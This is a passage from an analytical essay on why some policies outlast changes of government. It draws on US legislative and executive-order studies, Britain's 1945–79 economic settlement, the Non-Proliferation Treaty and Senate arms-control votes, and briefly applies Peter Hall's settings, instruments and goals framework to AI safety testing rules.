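Maltzman and Shipan found that laws passed under divided government are amended sooner than other laws, while Ragusa found that they last longer before being repealed. Both findings can be right. When two hostile parties write a law together, both may want to adjust its details later, but each may also have something to lose if the whole law is repealed.

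Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The two measures also overlap, since a bill that strikes out one clause of an older law both repeals a provision and amends the law. Part of the gap may come from how long each study followed its laws, because Ragusa's result depended on long observation.

Divided government is also not a reliable stand-in for bipartisan agreement. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed with heavy Republican support while Democrats held the presidency and both houses. In 1990 a Republican president agreed a deficit reduction law with a Democratic Congress, and it passed the House by only 228 votes to 200. A finding about who controlled the government is therefore weak evidence on whether winning votes from the other side helps a law survive.

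### Does a bipartisan vote make a law last?

In 2009 Senator Max Baucus, a Democrat, spent months trying to win Republican votes for health care reform. He argued that a bipartisan law would be "more durable, long-lasting". In *The bipartisan sustainability meme*, Nyhan called this belief conventional wisdom in Washington and thought it plausible but unproven.

Maltzman and Shipan's result on narrow margins is weaker support for Baucus than it first appears, because they measured a law's margin by the percentage of legislators who voted yes, in whichever house had the closer vote, without regard to party. A majority party seeking 60 Senate votes needed at least one from the other party in 2009, when Democrats held 59 seats, and at least ten in early 2001, when Republicans held 50. When Nyhan asked about this, Shipan ran a new analysis using the number of minority-party votes against each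 bill, and found no statistically significant relationship with how soon Congress amended the law.

The new analysis was preliminary, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in such data. It also left out one of Baucus's expectations, that mistakes in a bipartisan law would be easier to fix. Congress has to amend a law to fix it, so a study that treats amendment as the end of the original bargain counts those repairs against bipartisan laws.

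Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, looked instead at three of the fiercest repeal campaigns in American history. They chose them with the help of a count of *New York Times* articles that mention both "Congress" and "repeal", in which the tallest peaks on domestic policy since 1900 all belong to three measures:

- **Prohibition.** The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the making and sale of alcohol, passed Congress in 1917 with no visible party divide. The country repealed it in 1933.
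- **Section 14b of the Taft-Hartley Act.** This 1947 clause lets states ban contracts that require workers to pay union fees. Republicans wrote the act, and most House Democrats voted for it. Democratic platforms called for repealing some or all of it nine times between 1948 and 1980, but the clause is still law.
- **The Affordable Care Act.** Democrats passed it alone in 2010, and its core survived the repeal attempt of 2017.

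Only Prohibition, the measure with the broadest support at the start, disappeared. It also had the strongest legal protection of the three, because repealing a constitutional amendment takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Some opponents had foreseen in the original debates that the ban might be unenforceable. In all three disputes, urban and rural states tended to take opposite sides. Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft".

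Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially since Mayhew and Yan chose them because each had provoked a huge fight. This selection excludes laws that passed by broad votes and then attracted no opposition. Still, Prohibition shows that a broad vote and a high legal barrier to repeal are not enough to keep a law in place if many people refuse to obey it.

Two more recent laws fit Baucus's view better. Ragusa asked in *Undoing Past Policies* what the Republican victory of 2024 would mean for laws such as the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidized computer chip factories. No Republican had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress passed a bill that ended or shortened many of its tax credits, although much of the investment had gone to Republican districts. The same bill raised the bipartisan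 CHIPS Act's tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%.

The votes may not have made the difference. Members of both parties saw chip factories as a way to compete with China, and that shared aim could explain both the bipartisan vote in 2022 and the larger credit in 2025. This problem affects every study here, because Congress tends to pass laws by wide margins on subjects where the parties already agree. A divisive bill that gains ten votes through concessions may not last as well as one that gains ten votes from legislators who wanted it anyway.

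Broad votes are also common. According to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, more than 80% of the laws passed since 2012 had the support of majorities of both parties. Many of the laws that later Congresses cut back will have passed that way too. Laws that barely pass tend to be amended sooner, but nobody has shown that votes from the minority party protect a law, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than Baucus made.

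### Executive orders

Acting alone, any president can revoke earlier executive orders, but later presidents have not revoked about three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 issued between 1937 and January 2021.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis on executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and argued that how long an order lasts depends on its features and on the later political climate. Thrower expected orders issued under divided government to be more moderate, and so to last longer. Data up to 2020 fit this pattern. The average chance that an order would fall during the next full presidential term was about 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government.

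These estimates depend partly on one event. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders at once, most of them obsolete, and these make up almost a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's data. The main effects weaken when Thrower excludes them.

The averages also obscure a recent jump in the number of revocations. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. Trump's mass rescission of Biden's orders in January 2025 was far larger. The older record probably understates the risk to any order a president now signs on a subject the parties dispute.

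Some orders have effects that a successor cannot reverse. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but most of the returned equipment was scrap by then. In Michigan the National Guard had used old armored vehicles for target practice. The policy largely survived in practice after it was revoked, whereas the TikTok law stayed on the books but largely went unenforced.

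Orders of this kind also tend to stay formally in force longer. Presidents later revoked about 21% of the orders that directly moved, released or set aside government property, staff or information, compared with 30% of other orders. A requirement that companies keep reporting safety tests is among the more vulnerable orders, because it works only while officials keep asking for the results.

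## The postwar economic settlement, 1945 to 1979

The statistical studies do little to explain why a government with the votes to repeal its rivals' laws would keep them. Before taking office in 1951, British Conservatives spent six years opposing a Labour government that took about a fifth of the economy into public ownership and set up a free health service. They then governed for thirteen years, with a majority of 100 seats from 1959, and kept most of what Labour had done.

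### From the wartime coalition to Butskellism

Labour and the Conservatives had both helped to plan the settlement during the war, when they governed with the Liberals under Winston Churchill from 1940 to 1945. In June 1941 a Labour minister, Arthur Greenwood, set up a committee under the economist William Beveridge to survey the country's patchwork of social insurance schemes. *Social Insurance and Allied Services* (Beveridge, 1942) proposed a single national system covering unemployment, sickness and old age. The plan assumed that the state would also provide a health service for everyone and prevent mass unemployment.

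Kingsley Wood, the Conservative chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister), was among the early objectors to the Beveridge Report, according to *The Beveridge Report at 80* (Williams and Hickson, 2022). When the House of Commons debated the plan in February 1943, most Labour backbenchers voted against their own coalition government because they thought ministers were too lukewarm about it.

In May 1944 the coalition published a white paper, a statement of government policy, accepting responsibility for "a high and stable level of employment" after the war. John Jewkes, who helped draft it as an official and later came to doubt parts of it, recalled in *Second Thoughts on the British White Paper on Employment Policy* that every party in the coalition supported it. The method came largely from the economist John Maynard Keynes. When private spending fell, the government would spend more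 or tax less to keep people in work, and when the economy overheated it would do the reverse. But the white paper was only a promise, and no statute ever required a British government to keep unemployment below a given level.

Labour won a landslide in 1945. It passed a national insurance law based on Beveridge's plan and nationalized the Bank of England, coal, railways, electricity, gas and finally steel. The National Health Service (NHS) opened in 1948. Conservatives had voted against the bill that created it, although they said they supported the principle.

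After 1951 the Conservatives sold most of the steel industry and much of road haulage back to private owners, but kept the other nationalized industries, national insurance, the NHS and the commitment to high employment. In 1954 *The Economist* invented a "Mr Butskell", a blend of R. A. Butler, the Conservative chancellor, and Hugh Gaitskell, his Labour predecessor. "Butskellism" became the usual word for economic policy that changed little between governments. Both parties also made patients pay towards some health care. Gaitskell had introduced charges for false teeth and spectacles, and the Conservatives added one for prescriptions.

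The Conservatives did consider alternatives. In 1952 Butler backed a secret Treasury plan, code-named Robot, to let the pound float. Critics feared it would bring back high unemployment, and the Cabinet rejected it. In January 1958 another chancellor, Peter Thorneycroft, resigned with both of his junior ministers because the Cabinet would not accept the last £50 million of the spending cuts he wanted. The party's majority of only 17 seats may explain its caution in 1952, but it had a majority of about 60 when Thorneycroft resigned.

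### Eisenhower, and a test of when an order exists

In the United States the comparable moment came in 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower became the first Republican president in twenty years. The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of the 1930s, had given the country public pensions, financial regulation and stronger trade unions. Many congressional Republicans wanted to undo much of it. Eisenhower left the top rate of income tax at 91%, although his tax reform added some deductions. In a 1954 letter to his brother, which Gary Gerstle cites in *The Rise and Fall(?) of America's Neoliberal Order* (2018), he wrote that if any party tried to abolish Social Security and the labor laws, "you would not hear of that party again in our political history".

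Gerstle, a historian, treats Eisenhower's choice as the point at which the New Deal became a "political order", his term for a set of ideas, policies and groups of supporters that shapes politics for longer than an election cycle (Gerstle, 2025). In an interview with the investment firm William Blair, he proposed testing whether a political order exists by looking at what the opposition does when it takes power. Woodrow Wilson's program fails the test because Republicans dismantled much of it in the 1920s. The New Deal passes because Eisenhower kept it, and Ronald Reagan's free-market program passes because Bill Clinton, a Democrat, continued much of it in the 1990s. By the same test, Britain's postwar settlement dates from 1951 rather than 1945.

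The test does not explain why the opposition gives way. Gerstle's explanation, in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Neoliberal Order Is Over. What Comes Next?* (2023), relies heavily on the Cold War. Fear of communism led Eisenhower to accept high taxes for defense and employers to bargain with unions. Without it, Gerstle suggests, Republicans might have cut the state back as they did after the First World War. This is plausible for the 1950s, but the New Deal order broke up in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was still a powerful rival, so the Cold War may have helped the settlement form but was not enough to keep it in place.

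An international agreement also gave governments room to protect jobs. In July 1944, 44 countries meeting at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, agreed to fix their exchange rates against the dollar, which the United States would exchange for gold. They could restrict flows of money across borders, which made it easier to cut interest rates without investors moving their money abroad. A new International Monetary Fund (IMF) would lend to countries that ran short of foreign currency. In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie called this compromise "embedded liberalism", because countries opened up to trade but kept the means to manage their own economies. These arrangements protected governments only partly, and Britain devalued the pound in 1949 and 1967. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, and Britain let the pound float in June 1972.

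### How it broke

British policymakers had come to treat inflation and unemployment as a trade-off. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a curve, drawn from almost a century of British data, in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. If the relationship held, a government could get more jobs by accepting a little more inflation. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment both rose, and Keynesian policy offered no good remedy, since more government spending would worsen inflation and less would worsen unemployment.

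Edward Heath, a Conservative, was the first prime minister to face the problem. He won the 1970 election promising lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller state. After unemployment passed one million in January 1972, he reversed course and introduced a large stimulus, then legal controls on pay and prices. His government also agreed to automatic pay rises if prices rose past a threshold, just before oil prices roughly quadrupled.

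Labour returned to office in March 1974, and inflation peaked at 27% the following year. In his April 1975 Budget speech the chancellor, Denis Healey, said many friends had urged him "to treat unemployment as the central problem", but he would not. He told the Commons that foreign creditors were providing 5p of every pound the country spent at home, and that their patience would run out (Hansard, 1975). Margaret Thatcher had been Conservative leader for two months and would not become prime minister for another four years.

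The government then caused much of its own currency crisis. The Treasury thought the pound was too high, and on 4 March 1976 the Bank of England secretly pushed it down by buying dollars. Naef (2022), in *The 1976 IMF Crisis*, found in the Bank's dealing records that it bought $232 million that day, fifteen times its average purchase over the previous six months. Currency dealers became alarmed and sold pounds too. By November the Bank had spent about $5.5 billion of its reserves trying to stop the fall.

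On 28 September Healey was at Heathrow airport, on his way to the IMF's annual meeting, when he learned that the pound was plunging again. He turned back, and Britain applied to the IMF for $3.9 billion, the largest loan anyone had ever requested from it. Also on 28 September, the prime minister, James Callaghan, told the Labour Party conference in Blackpool that "we used to think that you could spend your way out of a recession", but that this option no longer existed. He argued that it had only ever worked by adding more inflation each time, and that higher unemployment followed. His son-in-law, the economics journalist Peter Jay, had drafted the passage.

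The Cabinet argued for weeks over the loan. Healey wanted spending cuts, while the foreign secretary, Anthony Crosland, saw no case for a substantial change of course. Others, including Tony Benn, wanted to limit imports instead. Healey won the argument, and on 15 December he announced measures worth about £1.5 billion in each of the next two years, according to Hansard (1976), to cut government borrowing from 9% of national income to a little over 5% by 1978–79. He also set limits on the growth of credit. Part of the money came from selling some of the state's shares in the oil company BP, one of the first large privatizations, carried out by a Labour government.

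How far the IMF forced these changes is in dispute. *The politics of economic policy-making in Britain* questions accounts in which lenders and markets dictated the policy, and the timing supports this. Healey had refused to put jobs first in April 1975, and in July 1976, two months before he applied for the loan, he had cut spending and published a forecast for the money supply. He wrote in his memoirs that he would not have needed the IMF if the Treasury's forecasts of borrowing had been accurate.

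Labour kept full employment as an aim. In his 1976 Budget speech, Healey still promised the fastest possible return to it and described inflation as the main threat to jobs. According to *The Oratory of James Callaghan* (Meredith, 2013), Callaghan later insisted he had meant only that extra spending was wrong in the conditions of 1976. But Labour had built the settlement and had now publicly rejected the method on which the settlement relied, which made that method much harder for the party to defend against the Conservatives.

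Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, likewise began deregulating airlines and trucking before Reagan took office. In both countries, the old policy began to give way before the opposition won power.

Callaghan's remaining defense against inflation was an agreed limit on pay rises. In the winter of 1978–79 unions rejected a 5% limit, and strikes closed schools and left rubbish in the streets. Thatcher won the election in May 1979. Her government ended pay controls, let money move freely in and out of the country and tried to hold the money supply to fixed targets. In March 1981 it raised taxes during a recession, and 364 economists signed a letter of protest. Unemployment passed three million the following year, but unlike Heath, she did not reverse course.

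### Settings, instruments and goals

Peter Hall drew his distinction between settings, instruments and goals from these events. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) gives the example of a policy whose goal is to relieve poverty among old people. The instrument is a state pension, and the setting is the amount of the pension. Hall called a change of settings "first order", a change of instruments "second order", and a change that includes the goals "third order".

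| What changes | British example | Who drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Adjusting taxes and interest rates each year to manage demand | Treasury officials |
| Instruments | In 1976, fixed cash limits replaced spending plans that had let costs run over | Treasury officials |
| Goals, along with instruments and settings | After 1979, low inflation replaced low unemployment as the main aim | Politicians, the press and financial markets |

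In Hall's account, a change of policy goals begins with events that the reigning theory cannot explain, such as inflation and unemployment rising together, and not with small changes gradually adding up. Officials make mistakes because they are forecasting with a theory that no longer works, and ministers try remedies that stretch it, such as pay controls. Governments stop trusting their usual advisers, critics outside government find an audience, and rival parties adopt competing theories. The new goals take hold only when their supporters win office and change how officials work.

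Labour's measures of 1975 and 1976, partway through this sequence, were mostly changes of instruments and settings, and Hall dates the sharpest break to 1979. Most government economists were still Keynesians when Thatcher won, and Hall thinks Labour's failures did more to elect her than the appeal of her economics. But her theory mattered once she was in office. Heath had promised many of the same things but had no worked-out alternative to Keynes when unemployment rose. Thatcher had monetarism, the theory that inflation comes from the money supply growing too fast and that governments cannot create lasting jobs by spending more.

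Thatcher's new goal of controlling inflation outlasted the theory that had justified it. By 1985 her government had all but given up strict targets for the money supply because they had proved unworkable, but controlling inflation was still its priority. When Labour returned to power in 1997, it told the Bank of England to set interest rates to meet an inflation target, and it left the privatized industries in private hands. By Gerstle's test, this made Thatcher's program a settlement too.

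Later scholars have questioned whether Hall's sequence applies generally. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, argue that a failed theory is not always completely replaced, and that battles inside the civil service can matter as much as elections. *Paradigms and Paradox* points to the financial crash of 2008, which did not change policy goals, although Hall's account implies that it should have. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, found similar patterns of change in budgets at three levels of detail, which suggests a single process rather than three. Hall's categories are still useful for describing what has changed, even if his sequence doesn't predict when goals will change.

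### Was there ever a consensus?

Historians disagree about whether the parties agreed in these years. Paul Addison's *The Road to 1945* (1975) traced a new consensus to the wartime coalition. Dennis Kavanagh and Peter Morris later defended a looser version, in which ministers and civil servants shared a sense of which policies were practical, affordable and acceptable to voters. The parties could still argue fiercely within those limits.

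Ben Pimlott, a historian of the Labour Party, called the consensus a myth in 1988. He argued that people who lived through the period saw deep conflict between the parties, and that talk of a consensus became common only when it seemed to be over. *The Myth of Consensus* (Jones and Kandiah, 1996) collects essays by historians who found lasting differences between and within the parties.

The votes against the NHS bill and the fight over Robot support Pimlott, but what governments did supports Addison, at least outside a few disputed industries. One of these was steel, which Labour nationalized in 1951, the Conservatives began selling in 1953, Labour took back in 1967 and the Conservatives sold again in 1988. The settlement only required the parties to keep the same policies in force, which they could do without the kind of consensus Pimlott denied.

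Counting the NHS as part of the settlement and steel as an exception also relies on hindsight. It is fairer to list what Labour had done by 1951 and check how long each reform lasted. Most of the large reforms lasted almost thirty years, but the next government reversed the nationalisation of steel and road haulage.

### Why the health service outlived the rest

By the time Thatcher left office in 1990, her government had sold the telephone, gas, steel and water industries and more than a million council homes, but the NHS was still free to patients and funded mainly by taxes. In 1982 a government think tank had suggested replacing it with private insurance. After the paper leaked, Thatcher told her party conference that the service was "safe with us". Her later reforms made hospitals compete for contracts, which in Hall's terms changed the instruments but kept the goal.

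Policy feedback is the obvious explanation for the NHS's survival. Nearly every family used it and about a million people worked for it, so many voters had reason to defend it. Eisenhower had judged Social Security similarly. But organized defenders were not enough to protect a policy. The coal miners had one of the strongest unions in the country, and they struck for a year in 1984–85 and lost. Relatively few voters lost anything directly when a pit closed, whereas almost all of them would have noticed a bill from the doctor. Council tenants had a stake in public housing too, but the government won many of them over by selling them their homes at a discount.

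The commitment to full employment collapsed even though many people benefited from it. It relied on a theory about how spending affects jobs, and when the theory stopped working, ministers no longer knew how to keep their promise. Keynesians and monetarists could both run the NHS because it did not depend on a theory of inflation. The NHS also had hospitals, staff and a founding statute, while the full employment commitment rested only on a white paper. These are two cases from one country, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the NHS outlasting full employment.

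### From an economy to a technology

Hall expected his account to apply to arms control, environmental regulation and energy policy, because specialists dominate those fields as they dominated the Treasury. It can also be applied to AI. If a law requires developers to test models above a certain size, the size threshold is a setting, the testing requirement is an instrument and preventing serious harm is the goal. A new government that raised the threshold would be adjusting the settlement. If it kept the tests but used them mainly to promote exports, it would have replaced the goal, and someone reading only the statute might miss the change.

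The economic case is a poorer guide to how such a policy would fail. Britain published monthly figures for prices and unemployment, so both parties could see that the old method was not working. Safety rules have no comparable figure. After ten years without a disaster, one party could conclude that the tests work and the other that the danger was always small. An accident would be harder to ignore, but it would not settle the argument either, because some people would blame the rule and others would say that it had been too weak.

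Economic mistakes are also usually easier to reverse than mistakes in governing risky technologies. Heath and Healey could try a policy, watch the results and change course within a year or two, though this did real harm to people who lost their jobs. Governments may not get a second attempt after someone releases a dangerous pathogen or an AI model that anyone can copy.

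## Nuclear weapons: the non-proliferation treaty and US-Russian arms control

Both parties in Washington have supported the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, for more than half a century. Cross-party agreement on the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons did not last as long. The Senate approved these treaties almost unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but they had begun to divide the parties by the end of the 1990s. The last of them expired in February 2026.

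### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear operation, from uranium mines to reactors, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first and discuss inspections afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

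The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. China became the fifth nuclear power in October 1964.

The negotiations that followed stalled for a long time over West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several countries, and Soviet negotiators refused any treaty that left Germans with a share in it. President Lyndon Johnson dropped the plan. In August 1967 the two superpowers put forward identical drafts, which countries without nuclear weapons then pushed them to improve. The Senate had already endorsed the goal of a non-proliferation treaty in 1966, by 84 votes to none.

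Johnson signed the treaty in July 1968 and hoped for quick approval, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August. Richard Nixon, then the Republican candidate for president, said he supported the treaty but opposed ratifying it straight after an invasion. Once in office he asked for the Senate's consent, which it gave in March 1969 by 83 votes to 15, with large majorities of both parties in favor. But Nixon kept his Democratic predecessor's policy without much believing in it, as Eisenhower had done with parts of the New Deal. A directive of February 1969 told American officials not to press other governments, particularly West Germany's, to ratify.

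### The bargain

The non-proliferation treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

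The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 after a proposal by President Dwight Eisenhower. Some proposals for governing AI use the agency as a model. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, compare it with the records, fit seals and cameras, and look for anything missing. The agency aims to notice quickly if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, disappears.

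Inspections under the treaty work only for material a country admits to having. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to sign it.

Most of the treaty's burdens fell on other countries. It did not require the United States to scrap any weapons, and its promise to negotiate disarmament had no deadline. Politicians who cared most about military strength could support it because it preserved an American advantage and limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Those who cared most about disarmament got an inspection system and a written promise to negotiate. Companies could sell reactors abroad with less fear that the buyers would build bombs. This was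 the kind of agreement Sunstein described, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Both parties could claim some of the credit, since Eisenhower had proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency, Johnson had negotiated the treaty and Nixon had ratified it.

### How the treaty took root

In May 1974 India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which passed the House by 411 votes to none and the Senate by 88 to 3. Under the act, American companies could sell reactors and fuel to a country without nuclear weapons only if it accepted inspections at all its nuclear sites, including those it had built itself. Countries that wanted American technology now had a commercial reason to accept the treaty's rules. The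 other main suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992.

The two parties have also weakened the rule together. In 2008 the Senate voted 86 to 13 to let George W. Bush's administration open nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the treaty. Supporters in both parties wanted India as a partner in Asia.

The treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long it would last. In May 1995 they agreed without a vote to extend it indefinitely, as Bill Clinton's administration had urged, and it has needed no renewal since. Arab governments objected that Israel had nuclear weapons and had never joined, so the deal included a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

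Kennedy feared 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. They are the five that the treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Kennedy was giving a warning about what might happen if nobody acted, more than an estimate. Many countries could rely on an American promise to defend them, and Washington put heavy pressure on allies that wavered. In the 1970s it pressed both South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons work. But the treaty made that pressure easier to apply, because a government that had signed it was breaking its own promise if it pursued weapons.

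### Arms control in the Senate

Arms control between Washington and Moscow began with as much support as the NPT. Most of the party shares in the table come from *The Ratification Premium*, a study by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz of how presidents win Senate approval for arms control treaties.

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
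| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Nixon (R) | 88–2, 1972 | 98% | 98% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Reagan (R) | 93–5, 1988 | 98% | 91% |
| START I | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6, 1992 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4, 1996 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D) | 48–51, 1999 | 100% | 7% |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0, 2003 | 100% | 100% |
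| New START | Obama (D) | 71–26, 2010 | 100% | 33% |

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each side's missile defenses on the theory that a country able to shoot down incoming missiles would be more tempted to strike first. They also agreed that year to limit how many missile launchers each had for five years, in a deal known as SALT I.

Jimmy Carter signed its successor, SALT II, in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, yet his administration broadly kept to its limits until 1986. The substance of the treaty therefore survived a change of party without becoming law.

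The test ban, which would have prohibited all nuclear explosions, was the first arms control treaty with a broad international membership that the Senate rejected. Republican leaders, who controlled the Senate's schedule, held the vote in October 1999 with less than two weeks' notice, although Clinton asked for a delay. Critics doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Only four of 55 Republicans voted for the treaty. Every president from Clinton to Joe Biden, Democrat or Republican, nevertheless continued the pause in testing that followed the last American test in 1992.

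### Trading treaty votes for new weapons

Democratic presidents signed three of the treaties discussed so far that limit America's own weapons, counting SALT II, and had trouble with all three. Kreps and colleagues explain this with a version of the saying that only Nixon, a known anti-communist, could go to China.

In their model each politician weighs spending at home against an advantage over a rival power. If the United States devotes a share m of its resources to weapons and its rival devotes a share r, a politician's payoff is

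(1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)

The number g is higher for hawks, who place more value on an advantage over the rival. In an invented example, both countries spend 25% of their resources on weapons, and a treaty would cut both to 15%. The dove in the table has a g of 0.64 and the hawk 1.44.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
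| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

A hawk and a dove both want the treaty if the rival will keep it. If the rival will cheat, the hawk is better off without a treaty, but the dove still gains from cutting weapons. Senators know less about the rival than the president does, so they can take a hawkish president's signature as a sign that the deal is safe, but they learn little from a dove's signature because a dove would sign either way.

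A dovish president therefore needs someone else to vouch for the treaty, usually a senator known as an expert on defense. Such senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and can ask for something in return. Their endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because an expert who expected the rival to cheat would demand much larger ones. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium, and presidents have generally offered weapons programs that the treaty did not cover.

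Nixon conceded little to get the military chiefs to support SALT I. They asked for new weapons in return, and he agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, steps that his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway".

Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber, and senators in both parties doubted his judgment on defense. Sam Nunn, a respected Democrat from Georgia, offered to support SALT II if Carter raised defense spending by 4 to 5% a year above inflation instead of the 3% he had requested. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter gave up on a Senate vote on the treaty.

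Barack Obama offered the most money to win Republican support for an arms control treaty. When he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities and programs, and in November he raised the total to about $85 billion. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republicans' negotiator, withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer in place and won over another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, with help from several former secretaries of state from Republican administrations.

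George W. Bush's SORT cut warheads by a similar amount to Obama's New START, had no inspection system of its own and passed the Senate with no opposing votes. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia for Obama, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have relied on asking senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal.

These cases cannot fully separate the effect of a president's party from the effect of timing. In both pairs the Democrat came second and faced worse relations with Moscow, Carter after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Obama after Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia. Democrats and Republicans were also further apart in 2010 than in 2003.

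The weapons spending that Obama promised in exchange for New START has outlasted the treaty. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) put the responsible agency's weapons budget at $20 billion a year, compared with the $8.5 billion a year that Obama promised in 2010. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the deal, since Obama accepted that the arsenal needed work. But laboratories, contractors and the states where they employ people have reasons to defend the spending, and no comparable group backed the warhead limits.

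### A deal without the Senate

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%, limit further enrichment and accept closer inspections. In return, the six powers would lift many of their economic sanctions. Obama made the deal as a political commitment on his own authority instead of seeking a treaty, because Republicans held 54 Senate seats and the 67 votes needed to approve one were out of reach.

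In March, while talks continued, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could end such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Congress then passed a law giving itself the chance to reject the deal. When opponents tried to do so in September, 42 senators blocked them with a filibuster. The deal needed only 41 senators willing to prevent a vote against it, far fewer than the 67 needed to approve a treaty.

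The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was easier to adopt than a treaty would have been, but it had weaker protection against withdrawal. Donald Trump left it in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Biden tried to restore the deal and failed.

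### How New START ended

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, carried on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could arrive at short notice and count the warheads on a missile. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years.

New START came close to expiring in 2021. In late 2020, the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused. Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to the full five-year extension two weeks after Biden took office. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing data and refused to resume inspections, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The State Department later judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024, but had not breached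 it on a large scale.

New START therefore survived the changes from Obama to Trump and from Trump to Biden, so it is durable by the definition used here. But it could not be extended again, and a replacement treaty would require new terms, Russia's agreement and the votes of 67 senators.

In September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries observe the New START limits for another year, without inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump promised a better agreement. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks, arguing that the United States and Russia had far more weapons and should cut first.

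Nine months later, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their statement had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that by December the United States had still not opened negotiations with Russia or China.

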